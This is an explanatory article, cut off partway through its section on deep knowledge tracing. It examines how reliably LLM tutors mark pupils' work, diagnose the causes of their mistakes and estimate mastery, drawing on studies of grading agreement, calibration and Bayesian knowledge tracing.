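# Can large language model tutors be trusted in schools? Reliable assessment, adaptation and responsible tutoring

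## What a tutor must judge about a pupil, and what makes a judgement reliable

An LLM tutor is a tutoring program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes the replies to the pupil. The pupil types an answer or a question, and the program responds with a comment, a hint, an explanation or another problem. In the late 1960s, long before LLMs, researchers began building intelligent tutoring systems (ITSs), which contain an explicit model of the subject, of the pupil and of teaching rules. By 2006, when VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* described how such programs work, high schools were typically using one of them, the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, two days a week in algebra classes. An LLM tutor differs from these systems mainly in that it can respond to almost anything a pupil types, in almost any subject, without a developer writing the lesson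 first.

Schools have been slow to buy AI tutors. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 US school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 76% of schools had no licence or contract for AI-powered tutoring, although in 90% of them teachers were using generative AI by June 2025. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, presumably in large part through general chatbots that no school selected. Many pupils do not use the AI tutors that their schools supply. In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026), Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, says that researchers' biggest finding so far is very low take-up. The UK government has chosen six companies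 to help develop AI tutoring tools for schools, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026), while the two largest US school districts have restricted AI for the 2026-27 school year. New York City barred elementary and middle school pupils from using AI tools and Los Angeles barred all pupils, according to Merod (2026), in *A summer of AI bans in schools*.

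A tutor can only adapt to a pupil if it judges the pupil well. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (December 2025), Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues test whether LLMs can provide "accurate and stable assessment of learners' evolving states". They call this the "baseline requirement" of responsible tutoring and put it ahead of explainability, privacy and the other things people want from responsible AI. After an experiment with one language model, they conclude that LLMs alone do not meet the requirement.

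### One turn of tutoring

VanLehn describes a tutoring system as two nested loops. The outer loop picks each task. The inner loop runs once for every step the pupil takes in solving the task, and the system does most of its judging there.

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) uses the equation 3(2x + 4) - 2 = 16 to illustrate the records of Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for practising equations. A pupil adds 2 to both sides and writes 3(2x + 4) = 18, then divides by 3 and writes 2x + 4 = 6. Both steps are correct, but the pupil's next line, x + 4 = 3, is wrong.

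The tutor has to mark that line wrong, because dividing both sides by 2 should also turn the 4 into a 2. That gives x + 2 = 3 and so x = 1, but the pupil is heading for x = -1. Marking is not always this simple. A pupil who began by multiplying out the bracket, to get 6x + 12 - 2 = 16, would also have been right, but would have needed more steps. VanLehn points out that whether a tutor should accept a longer method is for the teachers of the course to decide, because "correct" in a tutoring system means consistent with the purpose of the lesson.

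A tutor must also judge why the pupil made the error. The pupil divided 2x and 6 by 2 and left the 4 alone. In Borchers and Shou's example records, a parent describes an error of this kind to a child as "you are missing division on constant 4". That is a fair description, but it doesn't explain the error. The pupil may believe that division applies only to the term with x in it, or may know better and have been careless, which psychologists call a slip. Andes, a physics tutor that VanLehn describes, points out a slip immediately so that the pupil does not waste time looking for a deep misconception. For a possible misunderstanding, it only colours the step red and lets the pupil ask for more.

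A tutor that misjudges the cause of a pupil's mistake will help with the wrong problem. Wendy Graham, a mother in New Mexico, gave LA School Report an example from Amira, an AI reading tutor. When her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", Amira prompted her to repeat it and spend time defining it. Graham said her daughter knew what the word meant and had only failed to decode the letters. One parent's story is weak evidence about Amira, but it clearly illustrates how a program can detect a mistake and address the wrong problem.

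After judging the cause of an error, the tutor must estimate what the pupil knows. VanLehn divides a subject into knowledge components, each a single fact, rule, concept or procedure. Mastery of a component is the probability that the pupil will apply it when the task needs it. Suppose the tutor had put this pupil's mastery of dividing a constant at 60%. After seeing the line x + 4 = 3, it might lower that estimate to 45%. It should raise its estimate for adding a number to both sides, which the pupil has just done correctly. The tutor has to infer mastery from the lines the pupil enters because it cannot observe knowledge directly.

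Finally, the tutor chooses a reply. It could say that the line is wrong and wait, ask what happened to the 4, explain that division applies to everything on both sides, or simply give the correct line, x + 2 = 3. Once the pupil finishes the problem, the tutor must also choose the next one. Some ITSs look for a problem that needs many components the pupil has mastered and only a couple that the pupil has not. These choices depend on the earlier judgements. If the mistake was a slip, five more division problems would waste the pupil's time. A hint such as "check your 4" will fix this line but won't correct a misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

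How much detail a tutor needs about a pupil depends on the decision. VanLehn's rule of thumb is that bigger decisions call for coarser assessments. For example, one number may be enough to decide whether a pupil should repeat a course, and a teacher has little use for 500 separate probabilities. A tutor mostly makes small decisions, about the next hint or problem, so it is the main user of fine-grained estimates.

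### Stored estimates and conversations

An ITS stores its estimates in a learner model, a record of what one pupil knows, which the program updates as the pupil works and keeps between sessions. In the simplest systems, this record is a pointer to the next task on a fixed list. In the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, it holds an estimate of the pupil's mastery of each knowledge component, which the program uses to choose problems. A developer can therefore look up, for example, the pupil's estimated mastery of dividing constants.

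An LLM tutor usually has nothing like this. A language model bases its reply on the prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any records the developer has added. Those records can be detailed. Borchers and Shou gave their models the current problem, the pupil's correct and incorrect steps, any hints displayed, the next step that Lynnette recommended, the knowledge components involved and the chat between parent and child. They could do so only because an underlying ITS produced the records. A pupil who pastes an equation into a chatbot gives it only the equation, with no record of their steps.

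Suppose a pupil left constants undivided four times on Monday. An intelligent tutoring system starts Tuesday with a low estimate for that skill, but an LLM tutor whose prompt contains only Tuesday's conversation cannot tell a fifth such mistake from a first. It helps if the developer saves Monday's conversation, or a summary of it, and adds it to Tuesday's prompt. The model must still work out what the pupil knows from the text each time it replies, though, and its conclusions may not be consistent from one day to the next. Hooshyar and colleagues' central criticism is that an LLM can respond sensibly in the moment without building a lasting model of what the pupil knows.

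The older design's learner model makes it rigid. VanLehn notes that for an ITS to explain a particular mistake, its developers typically have to observe pupils making that mistake, work out the cause and program the system to recognise it. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor treats any step it does not recognise as incorrect. An LLM tutor can at least try to make sense of a step, or a muddled sentence about a step, that no developer foresaw.

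### Accuracy, reliability, validity and calibration

Accuracy is agreement with the facts, for instance the share of steps a tutor marks correctly or the share of a pupil's next answers it predicts correctly. Reliability is how far an assessment gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Hooshyar and colleagues use "stable" in a similar sense, but also to describe how smoothly an estimate moves from one answer to the next.

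A reliable estimate should change as the pupil learns, but not when nothing relevant has changed. It should rise, say from 40% to 70%, over a run of unaided right answers. It is unreliable if it changes because the pupil wrote "halve it" instead of "divide by 2", or because someone ran the same program on the same answers again.

A tutor can be reliable and still be wrong. Suppose two tutors each read the same record of a pupil's last ten answers five times, and each time estimate the chance that the pupil will get the next question right. The pupil then answers ten more questions of the same kind without help and gets four right.

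| | Five estimates from the same record | Average | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 85%, 84%, 86%, 85%, 85% | 85% | 40% |
| Tutor B | 20%, 60%, 35%, 55%, 30% | 40% | 40% |

Tutor A's estimates hardly vary, and it would move this pupil on to harder work every time. A check of consistency alone would pass it. Tutor B's estimates are right on average, but a pupil gets only one estimate, not the average of five. Under a rule that moves pupils on at 50%, Tutor B would move this pupil on with two of its five estimates and hold the pupil back with the other three.

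Validity is how far an assessment supports the conclusion drawn from it about the pupil. An assessment can be invalid even when every mark is right. VanLehn reports that pupils click rapidly through hints until they reach the last one, which gives the step away, and that some guess at steps until the program accepts one. The tutor accurately marks their lines as correct, but this does not show that the pupils can divide constants. Tutor A might have reached its 85% from ten answers that were mostly right because the hints had supplied them. An LLM tutor runs the same risk if it spells out x + 2 = 3 and then treats the pupil's copy of that line as evidence of mastery.

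A tutor that gives probabilities is well calibrated if, when it predicts a 70% chance that a pupil's answer will be right, about 70% of those answers are right. If only 50% are, the tutor is overconfident, and any rule based on its predictions will move pupils on too early. Hooshyar and colleagues warn that LLMs are often poorly calibrated even when their answers sound confident. Good calibration is of little use by itself, however. In a class that gets 60% of its answers right, a tutor that predicts 60% for every pupil on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions cannot be used to identify which pupils need help.

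That tutor lacks the ability to rank, which researchers measure with AUC ("area under the curve"). AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting 60% for everybody, and a perfect ranking scores 1. However, AUC does not measure calibration, since halving all of a tutor's probabilities would not change their order. AUC is the main measure in Hooshyar and colleagues' experiment, so a high score there is evidence that a model can separate likely successes from likely failures, but much weaker evidence that a mastery estimate of 80% is accurate.

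### Judging before the next reply

Hooshyar and colleagues also want the assessment to happen in real time. An examiner can collect forty answers, mark them over a weekend and adjust the grade boundaries afterwards. A tutor must judge the pupil before its next reply, a few seconds after the pupil answers, and often from only a handful of answers.

A handful of answers gives little evidence of what a pupil can do. Suppose a pupil has met three steps that involve dividing a constant and got two of them right. A pupil who would get nine in ten right in the long run has a 24% chance of getting exactly two of the three right. For a pupil who would get only four in ten right, the chance is 29%. So the record barely helps a tutor distinguish a pupil who is ready to move on from one who needs the lesson again. After thirty steps, the two pupils would have about 27 and 12 right and be easy to tell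 apart, but by then the lesson is over. Hooshyar and colleagues argue that these early misjudgements are particularly harmful because they can delay help that a pupil needs or trigger help that the pupil doesn't need.

Ordinary test statistics are of limited help here. Item-response theory, a main tool for scoring conventional tests, generally assumes that once a pupil's competence is known, success on one question gives no further information about success on another. VanLehn observes that the steps recorded in a tutoring system seldom meet this assumption. A hint on one line affects the next, and tutoring is meant to change the pupil's competence during the session.

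A tutor that is unsure can also gather better evidence. Asking "what did you do with the 4?" may distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding faster than setting several more equations, provided the program can interpret the answer. LLM tutors should have an advantage here because they handle free text easily.

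## Marking answers and finding the cause of mistakes

A tutor first has to judge whether a pupil's answer, or a single line of working, is right. Language models from 2024 did badly at this. *TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) tested four of them on 223 topics taught by three families of intelligent tutoring systems. Partway through a problem, each model received a description of the screen and one possible next action, and had to judge whether the action was correct. The tutoring system's own rules determined the correct answer.

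No model recognised more than half of the wrong actions in any of the three families. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient. In the OATutor family it accepted 92% of the right actions and 89% of the wrong ones, so a pupil would have learned almost nothing from its verdicts. The models also struggled to produce a correct next step themselves. The best of them did so between 52% and 71% of the time, depending on the family.

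Weitekamp and colleagues conclude that no model beat chance at labelling wrong actions, which slightly understates how well some models did. Random guessing would reject half of the wrong actions, but also half of the right ones. In the Apprentice Tutors family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 47% of the wrong actions and only 13% of the right ones, so it could tell them apart to some degree, and its main error was accepting wrong actions. In the CTAT Mathtutors family, it rejected 36% of the wrong actions and 38% of the right ones, which is no better than guessing.

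These figures are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. Those models can solve far harder problems than the ones in these lessons and would presumably score higher. But judging someone else's half-finished attempt is not quite the same task as solving the problem, particularly when the lesson allows several routes to the answer. The test was also somewhat artificial, because only the Apprentice Tutors came with records of real students' mistakes. Another language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the wrong actions for the other two families.

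### Measuring agreement between markers

Most studies of newer models look at whole answers instead of single steps, and compare the model's marks with a human's. A plain percentage of agreement makes any marker look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two markers agree on 80% of answers and each marks 70% of them correct. If both marked at random at those rates, they would agree on "correct" for 49% of answers (0.7 × 0.7) and on "wrong" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), a total of 58%.

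Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the markers' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

For marks on a scale, researchers generally measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-mark difference counts four times as much as a one-mark difference. By convention, 0.70 is acceptable and 0.80 is the target for real use, though a marker can reach 0.80 while often being one mark out.

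### Short answers in maths, science and English

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on school work. Four models re-marked 822 Massachusetts state test answers by pupils from grade 3 to high school, which trained human raters had already marked. For each question, the models had the official marking scheme and sample answers at different scores. The results below show quadratic weighted kappa against the official marks, with English split into its two marking criteria.

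| Model | Maths | Science | English: reading | English: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | not calculated | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

In maths, GPT-5 gave the official mark on 84% of the answers and came within one mark on 99%. The state reports correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 between its human raters, so GPT-5 agreed with them about as well as they agree with each other. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the official mark only 54% of the time, but its correlation was still 0.81 because it was rarely more than one mark out. An error of one mark out of four hardly affects a test total, but it could matter more in tutoring, where the model may have to decide whether to tell a student that the answer is correct or to point out a number to check again.

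GPT-5 was the best of the four models at marking maths but nearly the worst at marking writing, where both Claude models did much better. A school therefore can't assume that a model that marks maths well will also mark writing well.

An LLM tutor may perform worse in actual use, for several reasons. The models' maths and science figures leave out some answers (GPT-5's cover 273 of 332 in maths and 158 of 262 in science), and true agreement is lower if the missing answers were hard to mark. The test included some multiple-choice questions. Several of the paper's authors work for Colleague AI, a company that may have an interest in the result. Most importantly, a tutor that makes up a question on the spot has no official marking scheme or sample answers to compare with.

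### Essays

Essays are harder for both people and models to mark. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,545 trial exam essays by Estonian pupils in grades 9 and 12. Two people had marked each essay on nine criteria, for a total of up to 27 points. GPT and Gemini models from 2024 and 2025 then marked each criterion separately.

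In grade 9, the best models' totals differed from the mean of the two human marks by about 2.7 points on average, and about two-thirds fell within the range that the human marks allowed. The results were worse in grade 12, where GPT-4.1 gave 4.7 points too many on average, compared with a human average of only 13.9. A prompt with stricter instructions reduced the excess only slightly, to 4.3. For punctuation and spelling, a simpler statistical program built on error-correction tools did better than the language models. Karjus and colleagues find the results encouraging, but they propose using the models to help human examiners, who would still make the final decision.

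*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, and all three pulled the marks towards the middle, at around 61 out of 100. They gave about 12 points more than human markers to assignments that the humans had marked below 50, and about 12 points fewer to first-class assignments (70 or above). When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models matched the human degree class only about half the time, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026).

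Some of this would also happen with a second human marker. If a second person's marks were as spread out as the first's and correlated 0.6 with them, a 10-point gap in the first set would shrink to 6 points on average in the second, because some of the first marker's highest and lowest marks are mistakes. Each assignment had only one final human mark, so the study can't show how large this effect was. But random error doesn't explain why the models' marks were also much less spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% of the human one.

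The obvious remedies failed. Telling the models not to bunch their marks made none of them more accurate. Giving them the full marking scheme helped none of them and made Gemini clearly worse. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but also enlarged the errors, leaving the marks further from the human ones on average. Combining the three models did not remove the problem either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

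Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 features of the writing, such as range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. The human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the models' combined marks with 20. This suggests that fluent writing raises a model's marks more than a lecturer's, though it does not prove that the models ignored content, since good students may simply write better. These students were adults, but a school tutor with the same fault would give the least useful feedback to the weakest and strongest writers.

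### Marking the same work twice

Current models give nearly the same mark when asked again. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times with identical settings, including the one that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of assignments, depending on the model. A chat tutor may not use that low-randomness setting, but random variation was clearly not the main problem here. These markers resemble Tutor A in the previous section, whose estimates hardly varied but were badly wrong.

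Marks vary much more when something other than the essay changes, such as the wording of the prompt. Across 27 versions of the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. No version was best for all three models or for all three universities.

Marks also depend on which model is used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that two models whose marks correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Both ranked the essays similarly, but one marked far more severely. Upgrading a model to its next version changed marks by up to 13% of the scale. A pupil's marks may therefore fall from one week to the next only because the software was updated.

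Developers can reduce marking errors by adjusting a model's marks against human ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that this adjustment can remove. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays at intervals caught four of the five shifts in marking between model versions. Averaging several marks from the same model made the marks more consistent but no more accurate.

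Marks on separate criteria are often more useful to a tutor than the total, because they show whether to discuss the argument or the punctuation. But in *AI as Essay Grader*, from the Technical University of Munich, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often gave an essay similar scores on every criterion, based on a general impression of it. The later o1 model separated the criteria better. Marking each criterion in a separate request also helps, and in *LLM Judges as Raters* it halved the tendency to score them alike.

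### Why the pupil went wrong

Marking the line x + 4 = 3 wrong does not show whether the pupil slipped or believes that division leaves the constant unchanged. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can make this kind of distinction. It used transcripts of the speech in online lessons from Third Space Learning, a company whose human tutors teach school maths by talking with pupils over a shared screen.

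They chose 100 moments at which a pupil had gone wrong or got stuck, deliberately including many that were hard to classify. Each needed one of six labels:

- uncertainty, such as "I don't know"
- misattribution, where the pupil uses numbers from a different problem
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a conceptual gap, such as believing that 0 × n = n
- a procedural slip, where the method is right and the arithmetic is wrong
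- not applicable, for when the transcript does not contain enough to tell

Two researchers who knew the scheme well independently labelled all 100 moments. They disagreed on 29 and settled those by rereading the transcripts, without seeing any model's labels. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same moments. Each model had the full scheme, 17 worked examples and the dialogue up to and including the pupil's answer. Each labelled every moment three times, and the majority label counted.

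| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model and the final human labels | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| The three models' majority vote and the final human labels | 0.57 |
| One model and another | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the people. A developer who checked one model's diagnoses against another's would see a kappa near 0.77 and might well conclude that the diagnoses were sound. Even a stronger setup, Gemini 3.6 Flash at maximum reasoning, reached only 0.59 with the people.

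Much of the models' agreement came from a shared mistake. They used the label "conceptual gap" when there was no such gap, and this was their most common wrong answer for every other correct label. The sample contained only six procedural slips, which the three models labelled 18 times in total. About 11 of those labels were "conceptual gap" and only four were correct. There were too few slips to estimate the error rate reliably, but the models showed the same tendency across the larger groups.

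The models also often gave a diagnosis when there wasn't enough information to make one. Human labellers marked 21 cases out of 100 as "not applicable", while the models did so for only 9 or 10. In one of those 21 cases, the pupil correctly stated two division facts but was cut off mid-step, so the final answer was unknown. All three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Reteaching after every slip could waste the pupil's time and hurt their confidence. One of three experienced teachers and tutors whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed worried that the pupil would start to think "I'm bad at math".

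The models might do better than this in an LLM tutor. Inaudible words and confusion over who was speaking spoilt many of the transcripts, and a typed conversation has neither problem. A tutor that can see the pupil's working also has more information than the models had here. The study covers only one company's lessons in one subject, and nobody has yet measured how such misdiagnoses affect learning.

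### Judging what pupils find hard

A teacher who knows that half the class forgets to divide the constant will interpret x + 4 = 3 differently from someone who finds the step trivial. Language models may also find such steps trivial. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models over 4,000 exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate how difficult the questions were. The questions covered medicine, English reading, and the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the US college admission test. They compared the estimates with the questions' known difficulty for human candidates using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

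The models' estimates of question difficulty had an average correlation of 0.28 with human difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Estimates were better for SAT maths (0.41 on average) than for medicine (0.13), and the more advanced models tended to rate questions as easier than candidates found them. Li and colleagues call this a curse of knowledge. Questions that many people get wrong are often trivial for a model. The models' own wrong answers were an even worse guide to human difficulty than their estimates.

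Asking a model to play a weak, average or strong student had no consistent effect, but averaging its estimates across these roles raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* reports that combining 14 models raised the correlation to 0.66. The models' estimates therefore contain some information about what people find hard, although a tutor would need to run many of them to extract it.

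Later work on medical exams supports this. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) had models sit the exams and recorded how much probability each gave to the right option. On the certifying exam for US physician assistants, this probability had a correlation of up to 0.39 with how difficult people found the questions, compared with 0.27 for whether the model was right or wrong. The probability therefore gives some information about difficulty beyond whether the answer was correct. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.40 on the same kind of exam just by estimating how difficult the questions were, and several commercial models also ranked questions relatively well. Giving the commercial models a scheme for judging difficulty made their rankings worse.

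All of these candidates were language learners, college applicants or medical trainees answering exam questions, and ten-year-olds learning fractions may be easier or harder to predict. Difficulty is also an average over many people, whereas a diagnosis concerns one pupil. The FoundationalASSIST dataset, discussed later with the newer models, gets closer to diagnosis by testing whether a model can predict which wrong answer a pupil will give.

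### Language errors and mathematical errors

Pupils who are learning in a second language can seem to make a mathematical mistake when they only lack a word. Pureco-Razo and Ceron-Ponce, in *Separating Math Errors from Language Barriers*, give the example of a second-grader who calls a triangle a "pizza". They built a program to separate such cases from real misunderstandings. The program uses a small language model only to extract the mathematical claim from what the pupil wrote. It then uses fixed tables to translate everyday or Spanish words into mathematical terms, and fixed rules to compare the result with the expected answer.

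The program classified 73 of 74 answers from bilingual classrooms correctly (98.6%), but that figure deserves little weight because its developers built the program using the same answers and also set the labels they scored it against. On a larger set of 97 answers, the program's kappa was 0.88, while three small language models working alone scored between 0 and 0.24. However, the developers tested those models only with prompts designed to mislead them, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model alone would do with a sensible prompt.

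The program is also designed to label every mathematically wrong answer a conceptual gap, whatever the pupil's language. This ensures that it never mistakes a real mathematical error for a language problem. However, if a pupil knows how to halve a number but answers wrongly after misreading the English question, the program will always diagnose a conceptual gap. The study's most useful result may be the incidental finding that one revision of the prompt improved accuracy in geometry but cut it in fractions from 95% to 84%. A developer who fixes a tutor's diagnosis in one topic should therefore retest the others.

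### When trained people disagree

Human markers also disagree with one another, so it may seem unfair to fault models for disagreeing with them. Corsi and colleagues note that correlations between first and second markers in UK psychology degrees have ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. In Estonia's national exam for grade 12, an essay goes to a third marker if the first two differ by more than 30%, and 8.5% of essays needed one in 2024. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, agreement between the two researchers had a kappa of 0.59, below the benchmark of 0.70 that the study set for the models.

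In educational testing, a machine is usually expected to agree with human markers at least as well as they agree with each other, which is clearly a better standard than perfect agreement with one person. GPT-5 roughly meets this standard in the Massachusetts maths tests. On the university assignments, the result depends on the university. The best model's correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, within the range for pairs of people, but just below that range at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43). In diagnosing mistakes, the models' scores of 0.52 to 0.60 look about equal to the two researchers'.

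That tie overstates how well the models did. The researchers' 0.59 measures how well two people's first labels agreed, while the models' figures measure agreement with the final labels, which those two people had settled by discussion. The researchers initially agreed on 71 of the 100 cases. If they settled each of the other 29 by choosing one of their two labels, each researcher's first labels matched the final ones in about 85 cases on average. The models' kappas correspond to roughly 70 matches in 100. The models are probably somewhat behind, but part of the gap arises because the researchers were settling their own disputes, so a fair comparison would need a third trained person.

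Even at equal kappa, a model's errors would be harder to catch. Estonia's third marker is useful because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same essay, so a large error usually shows up as a disagreement. Two language models often make the same mistake, and comparing their marks would then not reveal it. A bias in a popular AI tutor also affects every pupil who uses it, in the same direction each time, whereas a severe teacher affects only one class.

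Low agreement between trained people is also a sign that the evidence in front of them was not enough. The researchers could respond by labelling a case "not applicable", and they did so about twice as often as the models. A tutor has a better option, because it can ask the pupil. So a fair standard for diagnosis would count how often a tutor holds back when it should, as well as how often it picks the right cause. (Whether tutors make use of a diagnosis once they have one is a separate matter, which comes up later with the choice of hints.)

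How strict the standard should be depends on what the tutor does with the judgement. If the tutor only uses it to choose a hint, it may be enough to agree with a trained person about as often as two trained people agree with each other, since a pupil can ignore a poor hint and carry on. If the tutor sends the pupil back to relearn a topic, or passes the diagnosis to a teacher, a mistaken "conceptual gap" could waste several lessons, and the opinion of one model, or even the shared opinion of three, is not enough to justify either step.

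## How knowledge tracing estimates what a pupil knows

Intelligent tutoring systems usually use knowledge tracing, which estimates a pupil's knowledge of each skill from the sequence of answers marked right or wrong. This sequence contains much less information than an LLM gets from a conversation. If a pupil writes x + 4 = 3, a typical knowledge tracing program records only that the pupil got a step on dividing constants wrong. The estimates also depend on the marking, so they will be too high if the marker accepts wrong answers.

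The two best-known methods are Bayesian knowledge tracing, which needs only four numbers per skill, and deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network. Hooshyar and colleagues compared their language model with deep knowledge tracing, so that method's faults affect how much readers can conclude from their comparison.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) in the early 1990s for a tutor that taught programming. As Corbett, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling*, describe it, BKT treats each skill separately and assumes that a pupil either has learned it or has not. It also assumes that pupils never forget. For each skill, the program stores the probability that the pupil has learned it, which it calculates from four others:

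- prior: the chance that the pupil knew the skill before the first question
- learning: the chance that a pupil who does not know the skill learns it while working on a question
- slip: the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway
- guess: the chance that a pupil who does not know the skill answers correctly anyway

Developers estimate these four numbers for each skill from earlier pupils' answers.

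After each answer, the program does two calculations. It begins by revising its estimate in the light of the answer, using Bayes' rule. Let L be the current estimate, S the slip probability, G the guess probability and T the learning probability. After a right answer, the revised estimate is

L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

The top of the fraction is the chance that the pupil knows the skill and answers correctly. The bottom adds the chance that the pupil does not know it and guesses correctly. After a wrong answer, the formula is

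L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The program then allows for the possibility that the pupil learned the skill during the question:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose the prior is 0.30, learning 0.10, slip 0.10 and guess 0.20 for dividing constants. If the pupil's first answer is right, the revised estimate is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which gives 0.69. The table shows this case and some others.

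| Estimate before | Answer | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | right | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | right | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 0.92 | right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | wrong | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Three right answers in a row take this pupil past 0.95, the usual threshold for mastery. In Corbett and colleagues' programming tutor, students did a fixed set of exercises in each section, then extra ones until every skill in it reached 0.95. Some tutors use a simpler rule and move pupils on after three right answers in a row. With these four numbers the two rules often agree. For example, a pupil who starts with a wrong answer and then gets three right reaches 0.96.

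In the last row of the table, the pupil answers wrongly but the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.11. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 0.01, and the learning step then adds almost 0.10. In *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (2013), van de Sande derives the level at which the two effects cancel out, which is (1 − G)T / (1 − G − S), or about 0.11 here. A wrong answer lowers any estimate above this level and raises any estimate below it. The program may therefore be working as designed when an estimate rises after a wrong answer.

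### How BKT can misjudge a pupil

BKT's estimates depend heavily on the four numbers, and developers can get these wrong without noticing. They can choose the numbers by matching the model's predictions to the share of a class that gets the first question right, then the second, and so on. Van de Sande shows that different combinations of prior and guess fit such averages equally well. In the example above, a prior of 0.02 and a guess probability of 0.40 would predict the same class results as a prior of 0.30 and a guess probability of 0.20, starting with 41% right on the first question. But after three right answers, the estimate would be only 0.58 instead of 0.98, so the tutor would set several more problems instead of moving the pupil on. Developers can avoid this by fitting the numbers to each pupil's sequence of answers instead of class averages.

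Even well-chosen numbers describe an average pupil. Corbett and colleagues report that in an earlier study, where all students did the same exercises, BKT's predicted test scores correlated 0.69 with the actual scores. When students instead worked until the program estimated that they had mastered everything, the predictions no longer distinguished between them. Yet those who had made more errors in practice still did worse on the test (a correlation of −0.64). This is probably because the program used the same learning rate for everyone, so it underestimated fast learners, who got more practice than they needed, and overestimated slow learners, who got too little.

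Adjusting the four numbers for each student brought the correlation between predicted and actual scores in the second group to 0.51. However, that calculation used each student's complete record, which a tutor does not have while the student is still working.

### Deep knowledge tracing

BKT also ignores everything the pupil has done on other skills. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) proposed an alternative, DKT, which uses one neural network for all skills, trained on the answer sequences of many pupils.

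The network receives one answer at a time. If the tutor covers 124 skills, each answer becomes a list of 248 numbers, with one position for "right" and one for "wrong" on each skill. The position that matches the answer contains a 1 and all the others contain 0. When there are too many exercises for this to be practical, DKT gives each combination of exercise and result a shorter list of random numbers.

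DKT uses a recurrent network, which means that it carries information forward from one answer to the next. This information is called the hidden state, and in Piech and colleagues' model it consists of 200 numbers. In the simplest version, the network calculates

hₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

yₜ = σ(W₃hₜ + b₂)

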